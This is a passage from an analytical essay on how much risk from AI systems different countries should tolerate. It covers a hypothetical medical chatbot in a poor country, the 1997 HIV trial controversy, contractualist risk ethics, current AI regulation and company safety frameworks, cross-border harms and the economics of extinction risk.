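3. So the company wrongs its users, even if they agree and end up better off than before.

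The philosopher Alan Wertheimer asked how offering a poor service can be worse than staying out of a country altogether, if the company is free to stay out and its users prefer a poor service to none. Those who say it can't be worse also have a practical worry, that a ban on poor services may hurt the people it should protect.

Suppose that 100 seriously ill people a year would die in the poor country without the health service, 40 would die with the cheaper version the company offers, and 20 would die with its best version. Compared with accepting the cheaper version, insisting on the best one saves 20 lives a year if the company complies and loses 60 if it leaves. Insisting therefore saves more lives on average only if the chance that the company leaves is below one in four.

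The easier it is for the company to do better, the stronger the complaint against it and the weaker its threat to leave. If the best version costs nothing extra to run, the company has little reason to give up the market rather than offer it. The risk that the company leaves is greatest in small countries, where complying with a special rule might cost more in legal work than the company earns.

Another argument does not depend on unfair advantage. Anyone who can prevent serious harm with little sacrifice ought to do so, and a company can often do this by giving poorer users its safer version at little cost. A company might object that competitors that never entered the country escape all blame while it is criticised for helping. Perhaps those competitors do deserve some blame. But the company already there knows about the fault, has patients relying on it and causes some of the deaths itself,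 for instance when its chatbot persuades someone to stay at home.

Whether the safer version comes at "little cost" needs checking in each case. If it needed more computing power that added 50 cents to each consultation, it would cost an extra 500,000 dollars a year and prevent 20 deaths, or 25,000 dollars per death prevented. That is less than a third of the patients' own VSL, so both the duty to do better and the plain cost-benefit test would support using the safer version.

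### The HIV trials of 1997

Doctors argued over whether to apply local or best available standards of care in trials involving pregnant women with HIV. A 1994 trial in the United States and France had shown that the drug AZT, taken during pregnancy and labour and then by the baby, cut the share of infected babies from about 25 to 8 percent. The course cost around 800 dollars, far more than most African health ministries could pay. Researchers ran new trials to find out whether a much shorter course, costing about 50 dollars, would work nearly as well. About 17,000 women took part, mostly in southern Africa and Thailand, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Tuskegee Redux?*. In most of the trials, some women got a placebo.

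Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American consumer group Public Citizen, criticized the trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 1997. They argued that the researchers should have compared the short course with the long one, as they would have had to in the United States. The 1994 data already suggested that shorter treatment did some good, so in their view a placebo group would leave babies to be infected for very little new knowledge.

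The journal's executive editor agreed. In *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, Angell (1997) compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left poor black men with syphilis untreated for decades. She wrote that researchers in both cases excused themselves by saying the subjects would have had no treatment anyway. She also cited the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, under which control groups were then supposed to get the best proven treatment.

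Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the two US agencies behind many of the trials, replied in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* that a placebo group shows definitively whether a treatment is safe and works where people will use it. The share of untreated mothers who pass on the virus varies between countries, partly because breastfeeding can transmit it. Suppose a trial without a placebo group found that 15 percent of babies were infected after the short course and 10 percent after the long one. A ministry that could never afford the long course still wouldn't know whether the short one was better than nothing.

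In February 1998, a trial in Thailand found that a short course of zidovudine halved mother-to-child HIV infections, from about 19 to 9 percent, and the sponsors stopped giving placebos. Another trial in Thailand compared longer and shorter courses without a placebo group, so the design that Lurie and Wolfe wanted was feasible.

In October 2000 the World Medical Association revised its Declaration of Helsinki to say that researchers should test new treatments against the best current ones and use placebos only where no proven treatment exists. Public Citizen reported that drug companies and their allies had failed to win a looser rule, under which researchers would owe participants only what was available locally. *In the Literature* (2001), in an American Medical Association ethics journal, found that the main ethics codes largely agreed on informed consent and on studying diseases that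 matter locally, but disagreed about what the control group should receive. The leaders of a US bioethics commission thought the Helsinki wording might be too rigid. The association later softened it to let researchers use something less than the best proven treatment for compelling scientific reasons. Participants must still face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm, which would rule out placebos for pregnant women with HIV.

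The critics largely won the argument about what researchers owe the people in their trials, but they never asked for a ban on cheaper treatment. Lurie and Wolfe wanted poor countries to get the short course sooner, even though it was weaker than the treatment American women received. In a later reply, Public Citizen blamed most of the unnecessary infections on governments that had failed to introduce the short course five years earlier.

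Two questions got tangled together in the dispute. To find out whether a treatment helps, a ministry has to compare it with what patients have now. To find out what a researcher or company owes those patients, it has to ask what that researcher or company could provide. A health service that beats having no doctor has passed only the local comparison. The gap between the best and the affordable is also usually smaller for software than it was for AZT, where the long course cost 16 times as much as the short one. A company that tried out an old version on patients without doctors, while selling a safer one elsewhere at the same running cost, couldn't use the AZT researchers' excuse. (The trial in Nairobi's clinics raised no such problem, because nobody had shown that the tool was better than ordinary care.)

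### When one person may put another at risk

Patients accept some risks in return for advice, but a developer decides how large those risks are, often without telling them. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks when other considerations override it. He rejects a rule that allows any risk outweighed by a benefit to somebody, because it would let a factory endanger its neighbours for the good of the rest of the country. Allowing only risks that benefit the person exposed to them would stop all traffic, since a stranger's drive does nothing for a pedestrian. So he considers the whole exchange of risks, in which drivers endanger one another and all get to travel. He proposes that a person may be exposed to a risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

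Hansson's rule depends heavily on the word "equitable." He imagines a society whose lower class does all the dangerous jobs and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He considers this unjust even though everyone gains. Patients in poor countries would be in a similar position if they always got the weakest version of each system while the savings went abroad. Hansson doesn't say how to measure a fair share, and he calls his rule preliminary, so it is more useful for identifying unfair arrangements than for setting a failure rate.

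Hansson also questions whether we may always add up small chances of death. Suppose a gas leak in a factory can be stopped either by sending in a repairman, who will have a 90 percent chance of dying, or by venting the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes and 10 if the gas is vented, so by this method he should go. Hansson thinks a reasonable person could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much risk on one man.

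Contractualists hold that an action is right only if we can justify it to each person it affects, and that many small complaints cannot outweigh one large one. They would save one woman's life rather than cure any number of headaches. But a health service that handles a million consultations a year will almost certainly make a mistake that kills somebody. If that person's complaint outweighs everyone else's small benefits, no company could ever justify releasing an AI system for such a service.

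Johann Frick argues in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) that we should judge people's complaints by the chances they face beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains this view with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. Any parent thinking only of their own child would choose the second, so Frick thinks we can justify it to every child, even though about a thousand will die. A third vaccine also leaves a thousand children dead, but everybody knows in advance which ones because their genes prevent it from working. Frick rejects this vaccine because nothing could justify it to those children.

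When every user runs the same risk for the same benefit, Frick's approach and simple addition give the same answer, because the total is one person's balance of benefit and risk multiplied by a million. They give different answers when the risk is concentrated in one group. The looser health system would kill about 12 people in a million consultations, a chance of 1 in 85,000 each. If all 12 deaths fell among 20,000 speakers of one minority language, each speaker would run a risk of about 1 in 1,700. At the local VSL, they would want 50 dollars a consultation to accept that risk, so a one-dollar price cut would not justify it.

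Rüger finds a flaw in this approach that matters for AI. If a company hasn't checked how its system performs in each language, then as far as anyone knows every user runs the same 1 in 85,000 risk, and the system looks acceptable. Frick would excuse this ignorance only if testing cost more than anyone could fairly expect the company to spend. Rüger thinks the verdict shouldn't change even then, because the same people are doomed whether or not anyone knows who they are. Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* would weigh complaints by the objective risk people face, not the risk decision-makers know about. On either view, developers shouldn't be able to make a system fairer by testing it less.

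Some critics think it is a mistake to avoid adding up harms across people. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that many of the proposed alternatives are addition under another name, and that the rest would forbid nearly all ordinary activity. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises a different objection, that Frick's approach can't explain why the victims of an acceptable risk should get compensation. A regulator doesn't have to settle this debate, because it can add up expected deaths to compare systems and separately check that no identifiable group is doing badly.

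### Releasing early, selling a worse version, testing less

A regulator can set a looser standard by allowing the same system earlier than other countries do, letting a company sell a worse version than it sells elsewhere, or requiring less testing before release. Companies may ask for all three at once, but the arguments for some are much stronger than for others.

| What the regulator allows | Because people are poorer | Because they have no alternative |
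|---|---|---|
| The same system, earlier | Weak reason | Strong reason if it beats existing care |
| A worse version | Good reason only if patients pay for the better one or get the saving | Weak reason if the better one is available |
| Less testing | Some reason if patients pay for the tests | Some reason if faults would show up quickly |

The case for releasing the same system earlier in the poor country is the strongest. Patients without doctors gain, the company isn't holding anything back, and a regulator who cares equally about everyone would do the same. One fair complaint is that rich countries could wait and learn from the failures, leaving patients in the poor country to test the system for everyone else. That would hardly be the equitable exchange that Hansson requires. The company could answer this by promising early users each improvement as soon as it exists, at the price they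 already pay.

Giving poorer people a worse version of a system is much harder to defend. Having no doctor is no reason to get the weaker of two systems, so only a difference in cost can justify it. Even then, the arguments from welfare and autonomy apply only if patients would otherwise pay the difference. For example, they might prefer a free service that runs on their own phone to a better one that uses up costly mobile data. That would be a sensible choice, and a company could offer it openly.

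Less testing can be reasonable when delay leads to deaths. Suppose the health service would save 80 lives a year if it works as well in the poor country as elsewhere, but would cause 80 deaths a year if it misunderstands local patients, and that six months of local testing would show which is true. If the service works, the delay leads to 40 deaths. If it doesn't, and nobody would otherwise notice for two years, testing prevents 160. Testing first is then worthwhile if the chance of a bad result is above 20 percent, or above about 5 percent if nobody would notice for ten years. Places with few doctors also tend to have few records of what happens to patients, so skipping the tests is often most dangerous in the countries where delay does the most harm. A small monitored release, like the malaria vaccine pilots, loses fewer lives than waiting for tests if the service works, and fewer than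 a full untested release if it doesn't.

Patients can't consent to less testing the way they can consent to a known risk. Willingness to pay for safety means little if nobody has measured how dangerous the system is.

### A common floor

A *common floor* is a minimum safety standard that applies everywhere, while countries choose their own standards above it. The simplest floor, a single maximum failure rate for the whole world, works badly. A global limit of 5 percent on missed illnesses would keep the health service, which misses 10 percent, out of the poor country, where it would save lives. A limit of 10 percent would allow the service there but would be no help in the rich country, whose doctors already miss far fewer.

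The arguments better support a set of minimum conditions that don't depend on how much a country's people earn. The system should do better than existing care for every sizeable group of users, not just on average. The company shouldn't supply a worse version than it sells elsewhere unless the better one costs more to provide and patients get the saving. Before a wide release, someone should test the system on local patients in the languages they speak and publish how often it fails.

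Above that floor, countries have good reasons to differ. A country with few clinics may release a system years before its neighbours, while one with plenty of laboratories may tolerate more false alarms to miss fewer illnesses, as the tuberculosis team in Manila did. A richer country can also pay nurses to check more of the system's advice.

The floor can also do harm. A company might decide that a language with 50,000 speakers isn't worth testing and leave those people out, and they could easily be the ones with the worst care. Waiving the test would put them back in the position of Rüger's doomed children, whose danger nobody has looked for. Sunstein's remedy for extreme risks is more useful here. He imagines poor people who face a 1 in 20 chance each year of dying from polluted water. Removing the risk would cost two dollars per person, but each would pay only one. He argues that nobody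 should make them pay the second dollar, but that a government or the international community should step in. Language tests are similar. If $300,000 of testing brought a working service to people who had no doctor, and it prevented ten deaths a year for five years, each death prevented would cost $6,000. That is close to the $5,000 at which the poor country's ministry can save a life with vaccines, so a donor could reasonably pay for the tests even if the company wouldn't.

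## Who should decide, and failures that cross borders

Even if a donor pays for tests in a small language, somebody has to read the results and decide whether the health service may open. Five parties could claim that job.

| Who decides | What they know | What a looser limit gives them | What a stricter limit gives them | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own illness, income and alternatives, but rarely the failure rate | Advice sooner, perhaps cheaper | Less chance of harm | Themselves |
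| National regulator | Local diseases, clinics and languages | Credit for modernising, savings if the state pays | Less blame for visible deaths | Its own government |
| Developer | The software, test results and user logs | Sales and lower costs | Fewer lawsuits and scandals | Shareholders, and courts that can reach it |
| Developer's home government | Whatever it makes the company disclose | Jobs, tax and exports | Safety for its own citizens | Its own voters |
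| International body | Evidence from many countries | Favour with members that want or sell the technology | Protection of its reputation | Member governments, especially those that fund it |

Only the users of a medical AI system both receive its advice and suffer the harm from its errors, and they know whether their alternative is a hospital or no care. But a patient can only accept or refuse the service, and she won't consider the false alarms that use up other patients' appointments. Users can therefore reject a system, but someone else has to set its acceptable failure rate.

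A national regulator can judge what a referral is worth in a district with one clinic. But its officials will be blamed more if they approve the service and 20 people die of its mistakes than if they block it and 100 people die without a diagnosis, because the 20 can be named and nobody knows which of the 100 it would have saved. Many regulators also lack the staff or the legal power to test software, as with the Penda tool in Kenya.

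The developer holds most of the evidence and has the clearest conflict of interest. Khlaaf and Myers West recall that Chauncey Starr thought technologists in a democracy should measure risk but not decide whether to accept it. He saw letting experts make that decision as a sign of autocracy.

A home government can demand the company's records, which a small importing country usually can't, but it has little reason to use that power for patients abroad. For example, American law lets manufacturers export some medical devices they can't sell at home, under certain conditions. A home government can also be too strict for foreigners, as the American regulator would have been if African countries were bound by its view of the dapivirine ring.

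An international body could pool test results and spare fifty ministries from repeating the same work. But it would struggle to inspect a company without help from that company's home government, and a patient in Malawi would have no way to vote the body's officials out.

### What experts prefer

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The idea that companies alone should set thresholds got the lowest score of all 98 statements, -1.43. The idea that governments alone should set them scored -0.42, and the idea of using panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected scored 1.08.

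The same experts wanted input from academics (1.43) more than from the people most affected by the risks (1.04) or the general public (0.66), and some doubted that the public knows enough to contribute. Two thirds of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada. Hardly any respondents were likely to depend on a chatbot for lack of access to a doctor.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) cites another expert survey, in which 51 to 78 percent, depending on the kind of risk, favoured having third parties set thresholds. Those experts were rating how well safety measures would work, which is a separate question from who has the right to decide. An outside engineer may set a better threshold than the company and still have no more authority to accept a risk of death on a patient's behalf.

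### Who sets the limit now

In practice the developer usually does, and governments check its reasoning to varying degrees.

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include much medical software, and for the general-purpose models on which chatbots run. The maker of a high-risk system has to reduce its risks until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act sets no acceptable failure rate, but for many medical products an outside body reviews the maker's case. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can follow a code of practice that independent experts delivered to the European Commission in July 2025. A developer that signs the code sends the Commission's AI Office its own criteria for acceptable risk, with an explanation. The Commission can object, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of such models.

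The code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI, so a missed case of meningitis is not among its main concerns. The Act also covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU, or whose output people use there. It would mostly not apply to a European company that offered a health service only in Kenya.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million for breaking it. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it lets each company set its own thresholds. A company is harder to fine for breaking a vague promise than a precise one, so companies may have a reason to be vague.

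India relies mostly on existing law to govern AI. The AI governance guidelines that its IT ministry published in November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" among their principles and propose assessing risk with evidence of harm in India instead of adopting foreign risk categories. They don't set an acceptable failure rate, which leaves that judgement to regulators for medicine, finance and other sectors.

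The African Union's 2024 strategy also favours faster adoption, especially in health, farming and education. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) report both in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* and object that developers design most safety tests for richer places. For example, only 40 percent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, so a clinic may lose the system during an emergency.

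Ireri and colleagues propose defining critical harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or an economic loss of 5 percent of a country's yearly output. Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophe in hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of 200 billion dollars would be about 6 percent of Britain's yearly output but 150 percent of Kenya's. The 5 percent rule would set the threshold at 6.5 billion dollars for Kenya and about 40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe.

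This standard is stricter for poorer countries, following the same reasoning as distributional weights. Researchers proposed it and no African government has to follow it, but it shows that local risk tolerance can mean asking for more protection.

#### What the companies have written down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. None of the 12 documented how it had settled on an acceptable level of risk. Nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on that level. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent on this criterion for mentioning research and information shared within the industry, which is not the same as asking the public.

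Several companies describe the harm they want to avoid. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI's limit for misuse is more than 100 deaths or 1 billion dollars in damage. Neither company gives the probability of such harm it would accept, so nobody can calculate its risk tolerance.

OpenAI and Anthropic also left themselves some room to judge their safeguards against what competitors do. Anthropic's framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If every company reasoned this way, the most careless company would set the standard for all of them.

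Stelling and colleagues, who work at the French non-profit SaferAI, graded documents rather than behaviour, so a company with good private practices could score badly. They also helped G42, one of the companies they assessed, write its framework. They scored a policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### Why a capability threshold isn't a failure rate

Most of these frameworks rely on *capability thresholds*, points at which a model can do something dangerous enough that the company must add safeguards. For example, OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity covers a model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish.

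A capability test counts the tasks a model completes in a laboratory but doesn't measure the harm it causes in use. To estimate that harm, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies the number of attacks in a year by their chance of success and the damage each one does, subtracts the damage that would have happened without AI, and adjusts for how freely people can get the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, each success does 10 million dollars of damage, and a model raises the success rate from 1 to 2 percent. The extra harm is 100 million dollars a year if anyone can use the model online. With the same capability, the harm might be 10 million if only vetted customers can use the model, or 300 million if the company publishes its *weights*, the file that lets anyone run and alter it, because users can then strip out the safeguards.

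*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* made a rough calculation for cyberattacks, where data on losses exist, but found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

Ordinary failures can also become less common as capability increases. A newer model will probably miss fewer illnesses, but it is also more likely to cross a threshold for hacking. The health service could miss 10 percent of serious illnesses without coming near any capability threshold. So even if a company follows its framework perfectly, a health ministry will still not know how often the service harms patients.

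Developers use capability thresholds because they can test for them before release. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that AI developers lack the long records of familiar failures that aviation regulators have. That is a good reason to use thresholds for catastrophic risks, which nobody wants to learn about by experience, but a poor one for a service that handles a million consultations a year, because follow-up calls would show within months how often it fails. Raman and colleagues add that capability tests don't replace estimates of risk and can hide a judgement about how much risk to tolerate inside a technical cut-off.

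### Asking people what they would accept

Polls are the easiest of several ways to study what risks people tolerate, but they measure attitudes to AI rather than tolerance for risk. Those attitudes differ widely between countries. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, using an Ipsos poll, reported that 83 percent of respondents in China and 39 percent in the United States thought AI products did more good than harm. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans.

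Many of the countries keenest on AI are poorer than the United States, but South Korea isn't, and Brazilians were about as worried as Americans, so income explains only part of the difference in attitudes. Online polls in poorer countries also tend to overrepresent richer, more urban people. More importantly, people may like AI because they assume it rarely fails, so a ministry can't derive an acceptable number of deaths from an 83 percent approval rate.

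#### Trading risk for health

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a choice experiment to help decide on a medical device. Martin Ho and colleagues asked about 650 Americans with obesity to choose between imaginary weight-loss devices. The devices differed in how much weight people lost, how long they kept it off, and the chance of side effects or death. The researchers used these choices to work out the highest risk of death that patients would accept for a given weight loss.

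In January 2015 the FDA approved an implant that blocks a nerve between the brain and the stomach. In its trial, patients with a working implant lost 8.5 percent more of their excess weight than the control group, short of the trial's 10 percent target. The FDA approved it anyway, partly because a survey showed that some patients would accept the risks for about that much weight loss.

Patients in such a survey trade risk against health instead of money, so their answers depend much less on income than answers about the value of a statistical life (VSL). A similar survey for the health service could describe 200 seriously ill people in a district without a doctor, one of whom would die for lack of a diagnosis. It could then ask how many deaths from bad advice people would accept in return for the service. Their answers would reflect unmet need almost entirely.

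The method has problems. Respondents haven't lived through the harm they imagine, and patients who accept large risks may be a minority whose preferences shouldn't decide the risk for others. The FDA could leave that choice to each patient and surgeon, but a ministry that sets one failure rate for everyone can't. Small probabilities also confuse people, as they did in Ghana and Kenya, so interviewers would do better to show a drawing of 200 people.

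People also seem to hold machines to a higher standard than the people they replace. Peng Liu and colleagues found in a 2019 study that Chinese respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. A regulator that only required the cars to be safer than human drivers would approve some that these respondents would reject. But more people would die in crashes if regulators waited for cars that met the stricter standard. I think regulators should explain this trade-off to people before treating their first answer as final.

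#### Citizen panels

Organisers of a citizen panel pick a few dozen people who roughly match the population, let them question experts for several days and ask for a joint recommendation. In 2019 two such panels in England, with 36 members in all, considered whether an AI system should be more accurate or better able to explain its decisions. They mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy for hiring and criminal justice.

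A 2021 Danish choice experiment by Thomas Ploug and colleagues had a different result. About 1,000 people chose between hypothetical hospital AI systems. They cared most about a doctor staying responsible for the decision, followed by whether the system's output could be explained, and they cared less about how well the system performed. The two groups lived in different countries and answered different questions, but the jurors had also spent days hearing how a less accurate system would harm patients.

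Unlike a poll, a panel of thirty-six people can't represent a country's regions and languages, and organisers can steer it through their choice of experts. A panel is better at deciding how to weigh children against adults, or one language group against another, than at producing a number such as 1 in 5,000. A ministry could therefore use a choice experiment to find out how much risk patients would accept for themselves, and a panel to decide how to distribute that risk.

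### Harm that reaches people who never agreed

All five candidates so far have been deciding about risks to the people who use the service, but some failures also harm people in other countries. If a chatbot recommends antibiotics too freely, its users accept the side effects, but the resulting resistant bacteria will spread to countries that rejected the chatbot. A criminal can use a model released in one country to attack hospitals in another.

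Suppose a company in a country with 1 percent of the world's population wants to publish a model's weights. Publication would bring the country $500 million a year, but it would also create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody uses the model to start an epidemic that kills a million people, spread evenly around the world. The expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, ten of them at home. If each death is valued at $2.7 million, the OECD's world average, the country's own expected loss is $27 million a year, so its regulator approves. The world's expected loss is $2.7 billion a year, more than five times the gain.

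A careful vote, an honest regulator and a perfect choice experiment would all give the same wrong answer here, because 99 percent of the expected victims live elsewhere. Local unmet need doesn't justify the risk to them either, because the model benefits the country's own patients and the people abroad gain nothing from it.

Even well-meaning governments can go wrong when any one of them can act alone. Suppose ten countries independently assess a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If one approval is enough to put the weights online everywhere, there is a 65 percent chance that the model is released. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. The risk grows as more countries and companies become able to build such models.

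### Growth against the risk of extinction

The most extreme harm that could cross borders is human extinction, which some researchers fear AI systems much more capable than people could cause. The economics of safety gives a clear prediction about whose tolerance for this risk would be higher.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that AI could raise economic growth to 10 percent a year, five times the American average, but that each year of using it carries a small chance of human extinction. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about 250,000 dollars and a year's consumption is about 40,000, so v is about 6. One more year of AI is worth it as long as:

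δ × v < g

If δ is 1 percent, the loss is 6 percent and the gain is 10 percent, so people should go ahead. If δ is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent, so they should stop at once. Jones made up both probabilities for illustration.

As people get richer, v rises. At a δ of 1 percent, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, which sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls.

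| Relative risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

People with a risk aversion of 1 should accept a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards, while those with a risk aversion of 2 should accept only 4 percent. When risk aversion is above 1, consumption alone can improve life only up to a limit. At 2, infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than the average American's is now, and that gain justifies at most a one in seven chance of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)*, which studies a danger that builds up gradually as the economy grows, likewise finds that people with a risk aversion above 1 should tolerate very little extinction risk, however fast growth becomes.

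Evidence on the value of a statistical life (VSL) favours the less cautious choice of risk aversion. In Jones's model, a risk aversion of 1 implies that the VSL has an income elasticity of about 1.2 for Americans, and a risk aversion of 2 implies about 2.2. The OECD's estimates of 1.0 to 1.1 are much closer to the first. But those estimates come from small risks and present-day incomes, so I wouldn't rely on them to justify a one in three chance of ending humanity in return for incomes nobody has ever had.

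#### Richer, poorer, older, ill

Jones points out that people in the poorest countries, and poorer people in rich ones, should be readier to take such a gamble, because extra consumption would do more for them. The rule above gives the highest yearly chance of extinction that a person should accept for 10 percent growth:

| Consumption, compared with the average American | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
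|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.9% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| The same | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Double | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

So the model predicts that rich countries will want a stricter limit on dangerous AI than poor ones. It can't be used to estimate how much stricter, because at a risk aversion of 2 it assigns a negative value to a year of life for anyone who consumes less than about a seventh of the American level. Many people in poor countries live on less than that and plainly want to stay alive. The model also assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If the early gains go mostly to shareholders in California, a farmer in Malawi would face the same risk of extinction for a much smaller gain.

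Jones finds one large exception to the cautious results. If AI also cures diseases, people would be risking their lives for longer lives, and extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Someone who expects to live 40 more years and could live 80 more with AI would break even at a 50 percent chance of immediate death, if they cared only about their own years and valued later years as much as earlier ones.

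Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive now will die without some new way to extend life. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that giving extra weight to the worse off shortens the optimal wait.

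A simplified case shows why age and illness matter. Suppose another year of safety work would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent, and that anyone who lives to see the technology work gets a very long life. Someone should wait only if their own chance of dying during that year is below about 2 percent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance is perhaps 1 in 1,000, should wait, but an 80-year-old with a 6 percent chance should not, and neither should a younger person with untreated tuberculosis. Poor countries have more people who are seriously ill and cannot get treatment, but their populations are much younger, so it isn't obvious whether they would prefer earlier or later deployment than rich countries.

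Bostrom had been one of the best-known advocates of reducing the risk of extinction, and Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, describes Bostrom's paper as a shock to people who knew Bostrom's earlier work. The paper's conclusion depends heavily on leaving out everyone not yet born. If future generations count, the case for waiting becomes much stronger, because a year's delay makes almost no difference to them while extinction means they never exist. The conclusion also requires the 20-year-old to accept a worse gamble for the 80-year-old's sake, and neither can opt out of the other's choice.

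### One limit for everyone, and who pays for waiting

The case for a common limit is stronger for failures that cross borders than for ordinary ones, because no country can keep the risk inside its own borders. For the health service, the best argument for a common floor was fairness to patients. With cross-border failures, even a government that cares only about its own citizens has reason to want a common limit, since it can't protect them by itself.

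*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, while leaving companies free to be stricter. Without a common minimum, companies feel pressure to match the loosest competitor. Google DeepMind has written that its framework protects society only if other developers provide similar protection. *AI risk thresholds*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that governments should agree on limits internationally, as it says they do for nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Nuclear power is a weaker precedent than this suggests, since Britain's regulator sets its own figures for acceptable deaths.

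Poor countries have a serious objection, because rich countries already have doctors and their caution would delay tools that others need more. If the health service saves 80 lives a year in one poor country, delaying it by a year in fifty similar countries would lead to 4,000 deaths. Those deaths are close to certain, unlike the ones the limit prevents.

Part of the answer is to restrict only the risks that cross borders. A chatbot on a company's own servers can give medical advice and refuse to help design a virus, so a rule against publishing the most dangerous model weights needn't delay the health service. But such a rule burdens poor countries more than rich ones. A clinic with a bad internet connection benefits most from a model that runs on its own computer, and a ministry that depends on a foreign company's servers can suddenly lose the service. Governments could allow smaller medical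 models to run locally and restrict only models that could do serious damage in other countries.

Where a limit does slow everything down, rich countries could compensate poorer ones for the delay. Suppose a year's delay would cut the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points. By Jones's figures, that is worth 12 percent of an average American's consumption, or about 4,800 dollars a year. The delayed growth costs them 10 percent, or 4,000 dollars, so they gain 800 dollars overall. Someone living on 2,000 dollars a year would lose about 200, so one American's gain could compensate four such people. High-income countries have roughly twice as many people as low-income ones, so their gains could compensate everyone in low-income countries, but not everyone in middle-income countries as well.

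Climate negotiations suggest that rich governments would resist such payments. A limit without the payment passes the Kaldor-Hicks test but leaves the poorest people with a loss that others could easily have compensated. Until rich countries offer something in return, such as free access to the medical tools they allow at home, a poor country may be right that refusing to sign serves its interests.
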